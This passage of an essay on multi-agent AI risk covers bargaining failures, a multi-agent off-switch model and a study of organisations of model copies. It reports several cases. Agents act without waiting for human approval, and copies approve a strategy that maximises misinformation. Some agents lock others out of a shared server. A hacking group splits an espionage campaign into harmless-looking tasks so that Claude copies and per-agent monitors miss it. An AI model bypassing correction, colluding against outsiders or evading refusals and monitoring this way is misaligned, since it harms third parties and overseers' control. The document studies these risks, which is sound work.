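The server example shows that such combinations exist, but not how common they are. A better rule could also help, since a limit of 50% each protects the server from two agents, and 10% each protects it from ten. But the developer has to know how many agents there will be, and each of the ten has to stay within 10% even when the other nine are idle. The agents could instead check the load before starting, but if two check at the same moment, both find the server empty. The simplest solution is for the server's operator to allocate the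 capacity. Most of the dispute is therefore about the last premise, since agents could talk to each other or ask a person, and governments could make rules.

### Faithful agents with opposed principals

An agent can serve its principal perfectly and still get into a damaging conflict with an agent that serves someone else. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that aligning AI systems wouldn't do enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the article, compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a total nuclear war even though both regarded one as a moral catastrophe.

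Bargaining can fail even between very capable agents. Suppose a buyer's agent can make one final offer for an item worth 100 to the buyer. The item is worth either 20 or 80 to the seller, with equal probability, and only the seller's agent knows which. An offer of 80 always succeeds and gains the buyer 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and gains 80, or 40 on average, so the agent offers 20. Half the time the seller's agent refuses, even though any price between 80 and 100 would have benefited both sides.

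The seller's agent can't solve this by announcing that the item is worth 80 to the seller, because it would gain by saying the same if the item were worth 20. Someone both sides trusted to check the seller's valuation would help, but making either agent more faithful wouldn't.

### Harm to people outside the group

Agents can also cooperate at someone else's expense, like the pricing agents that kept prices high. Whether making each system safe would prevent this depends on what "safe" means. An agent that is safe only in the sense that it does what its principal wants can still harm others. If a safe agent must also avoid harming others, a developer can train each seller's agent to refuse price agreements, which solves part of the problem.

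The remaining harm is too small to notice in any one agent's conduct. Suppose a navigation agent saves its driver a minute by using a residential street. One extra car barely affects residents, but a thousand an hour would affect them badly. Each agent could correctly conclude that its own choice did almost no harm. In 2018, David Manheim described a related problem called accidental steering, in which several systems together change a situation in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. The measure that system was pursuing then stops being a good guide to what its designers wanted.

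### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even if it has reasons to resist. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) asks whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible.

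They started from an earlier model with one agent, which can take an action immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action has the same value, u, for the agent and the person. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows u but the agent doesn't. Suppose u is equally likely to be 10 or −10. Acting immediately is then worth 0 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person approves the action only when u is 10. The agent therefore has a reason to wait because it is uncertain about u.

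To allow for mistakes, the model assumes that the person approves with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1},$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent defers to a person if it is uncertain enough compared with what it expects to gain or lose, and it defers less readily if the person is unreliable.

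In the two-agent example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, with one agent in charge of each and one marketing manager over both. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent on its own waits if it expects its campaign to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, so each would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ together. The table shows what the agents expect to earn, with agent 1 first:

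| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, even though both would expect to do better if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

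The formula also explains the result. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the total by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.384 from this, less than 0.48. But the variance falls from 1 to 0.32, so the largest expected gain at which it would still wait falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

If the values of the two actions add up, corrigible agents form a corrigible group. Whatever the other agent does adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from additivity can make it fail. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

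In the model, all the agents have the same principal and the same true payoff, choose simultaneously, and can't communicate. Agents with different principals could have more reason to act first, while agents that could talk might agree to wait. The manager in the example is also quite unreliable, scrapping a campaign worth 1 about 27% of the time. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting. The agents can override the off switch, and they wait only when they expect to gain from it, so this reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent trained to wait regardless of the payoff.

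An earlier version of the paper gives an example with two principals, countries whose cyber-defence systems can each act immediately or wait for human approval. Each system earns 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it earns 4 and the other earns 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and waiting has the higher expected payoff if the other system's probability of acting is below two thirds. As in the stag hunt, a reliable way to confirm what the other side will do could prevent the worse equilibrium, in which both act. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration because it doesn't fit their main model.

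Few studies appear to have examined corrigibility in groups of agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) gives each agent the option of asking a person for supervision. It also studies an agent defending against an adversary, and works out what the defender must believe about the game and the person's rationality before it will ask for help.

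### Organisations of agents

Experiments with language models have found groups that behave worse than their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model with organisations made up of copies of it. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal on a problem that had got a real company into trouble with a US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The agents in each organisation had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and emailed each other. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among similar roles.

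Another model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations.

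In one of the two software tasks, the agents built a system to recommend news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. Single agents most often combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Organisations mostly used a language model without such safeguards, and their systems recommended more misinformation.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself, but approved the strategy anyway. Simple review procedures didn't close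 the gap.

A newer model often did. The table shows how much lower the organisations' average ethics score was than the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the single agents and the organisations by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

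The results show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how an organisation of its copies will behave. They also give some support to people who would rather improve each model, since a better model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. Each organisation also had a single principal, who could have repeated the ethical requirements in every agent's instructions.

People can also exploit the division of labour. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, which had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. A model that would refuse the whole campaign may accept each task if none reveals the campaign's purpose. Monitoring each agent's work separately can miss the campaign for the same reason.

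### Copies that fail together

A test of one system can measure how often it fails, but not whether its copies will fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about one copy fails each day. If every copy reacts to the same trigger, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 copies fail together about once every three years and none fail on the other days.

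Shared errors also make models less useful as checks on each other. Suppose each of three models gets 10% of answers wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were more accurate. Using models from different developers should therefore reduce shared errors, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

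Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from different families. Bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents cited their peers' actions to justify their own. Bad behaviour could also start in many agents at once if they all read the same thing, such as a file in an AI company's shared code. Both can happen without the agents having a secret long-term goal, so evidence that a model has no such goal doesn't rule them out. Anderson cites a 2026 study that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate, so the danger may be modest for now.

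### Would aligned agents sort it out?

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause. In one, companies hand over their management to AI. The automated companies trade most efficiently with each other and eventually form a network that no longer needs anyone outside it. The network expands until it uses up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

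The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the systems in this story are badly misaligned. If a company's AI chief executive really served the shareholders, it would tell the board where things were heading and put as much effort into securing water for people as into securing electricity for factories. Competition might force companies to invest heavily, but Christiano thought preserving what people value would take very few resources in comparison.

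Critch answered that boards would give up control voluntarily. At first they would check regularly that the AI was doing what they wanted, but the checks would slow the company down, so they would tell the AI to manage without them. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the checks, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Small errors would then add up. If a system makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, its chance of making 10,000 right decisions in a row is about 37%.

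Christiano disagreed that this case is borderline. He thinks a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

Some of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Both sides accept that competition can push companies to use less reliable systems. Better alignment methods would reduce what a company gives up by being careful, and an agreement between companies would make it less risky for any one of them to be careful. The two sides differ more on whether boards could keep supervising systems that work much faster than they do, and on how hard such an agreement would be to reach.

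Another participant in the discussion argued that a few governments control enough of the world's economy to stop a disaster like this, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. One reply was that AI systems might be honest but bad at bargaining. Leaders might trust them because they are good at other things, and the systems might commit their countries to automatic retaliation, believing it will keep the peace. A war could then begin too quickly for anyone to stop. This is possible, but it requires leaders to give control of weapons to systems that can't predict one of the most obvious dangers of automatic retaliation.

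The case for leaving the problem to aligned agents is strongest when all the principals want to avoid the same outcome and there is time to ask them. For example, two agents that notice they are about to overload a server can ask its operator what to do. The case is weaker in the sale described earlier, where the seller doesn't want its agent to reveal the lowest price it would accept. It is weakest when the principals benefit from an outcome that harms someone else.

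### Better models and better rules

More capable models may solve some of these problems without special research on cooperation. Hammond and colleagues think greater capability may fix miscoordination but not conflict. If two agents share a server and have the same goal, being more capable helps them work out how to divide it. But if each agent's principal wants most of the server, being more capable also makes each agent better at taking it. The newer Claude models in the code-migration experiment reached far more truces, but some first locked the others out.

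People with opposed interests already live together under laws and contracts, and these apply to agents through their principals. If a company has to pay for the damage its agent does, it has good reason to control the agent. Liability works best when someone can identify which agent caused the harm and when compensation can make up for it. It works less well for the thousand cars in a residential street, because no single driver did much damage, although the city can close the street to through traffic. Agents can also do a lot of harm before a court hears the case, and no court has much power over two nuclear states. Critch also noted that antitrust rules can stop companies from agreeing to slow down.

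In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research programme for such problems, called cooperative AI. It covers how agents understand each other, communicate, make commitments that others can trust, and build institutions. A trusted check on the seller's valuation would be one example.

### What to work on first

Christiano's side of the debate thinks aligning individual systems is more urgent, because a misaligned agent can break any agreement made on its principal's behalf. Once developers have aligned systems, those systems could also help design better ways of cooperating. One participant was sceptical of multi-agent reinforcement learning research for this reason, and thought the more important coordination problems were between the people developing AI.

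In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger separate the problem of one person delegating to one AI system from that of many people delegating to many systems. Critch later argued that companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on the first problem, so an extra researcher would achieve more on the second. Christiano disagreed because few people were working on alignment at the time. He also thought customers might be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do what they wanted, so commercial pressure might not be enough.

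Even Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 1 for preference learning, a standard part of alignment research. Critch also predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would no longer be neglected at all by 2030.

Testing groups of agents is still uncommon, though it would be useful whichever side is right. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in developers' system cards, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5. Developers also can't test every group. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different instructions or several copies of the same model. General limits, such as a cap on the server's total load, also apply to groups that developers haven't tested.
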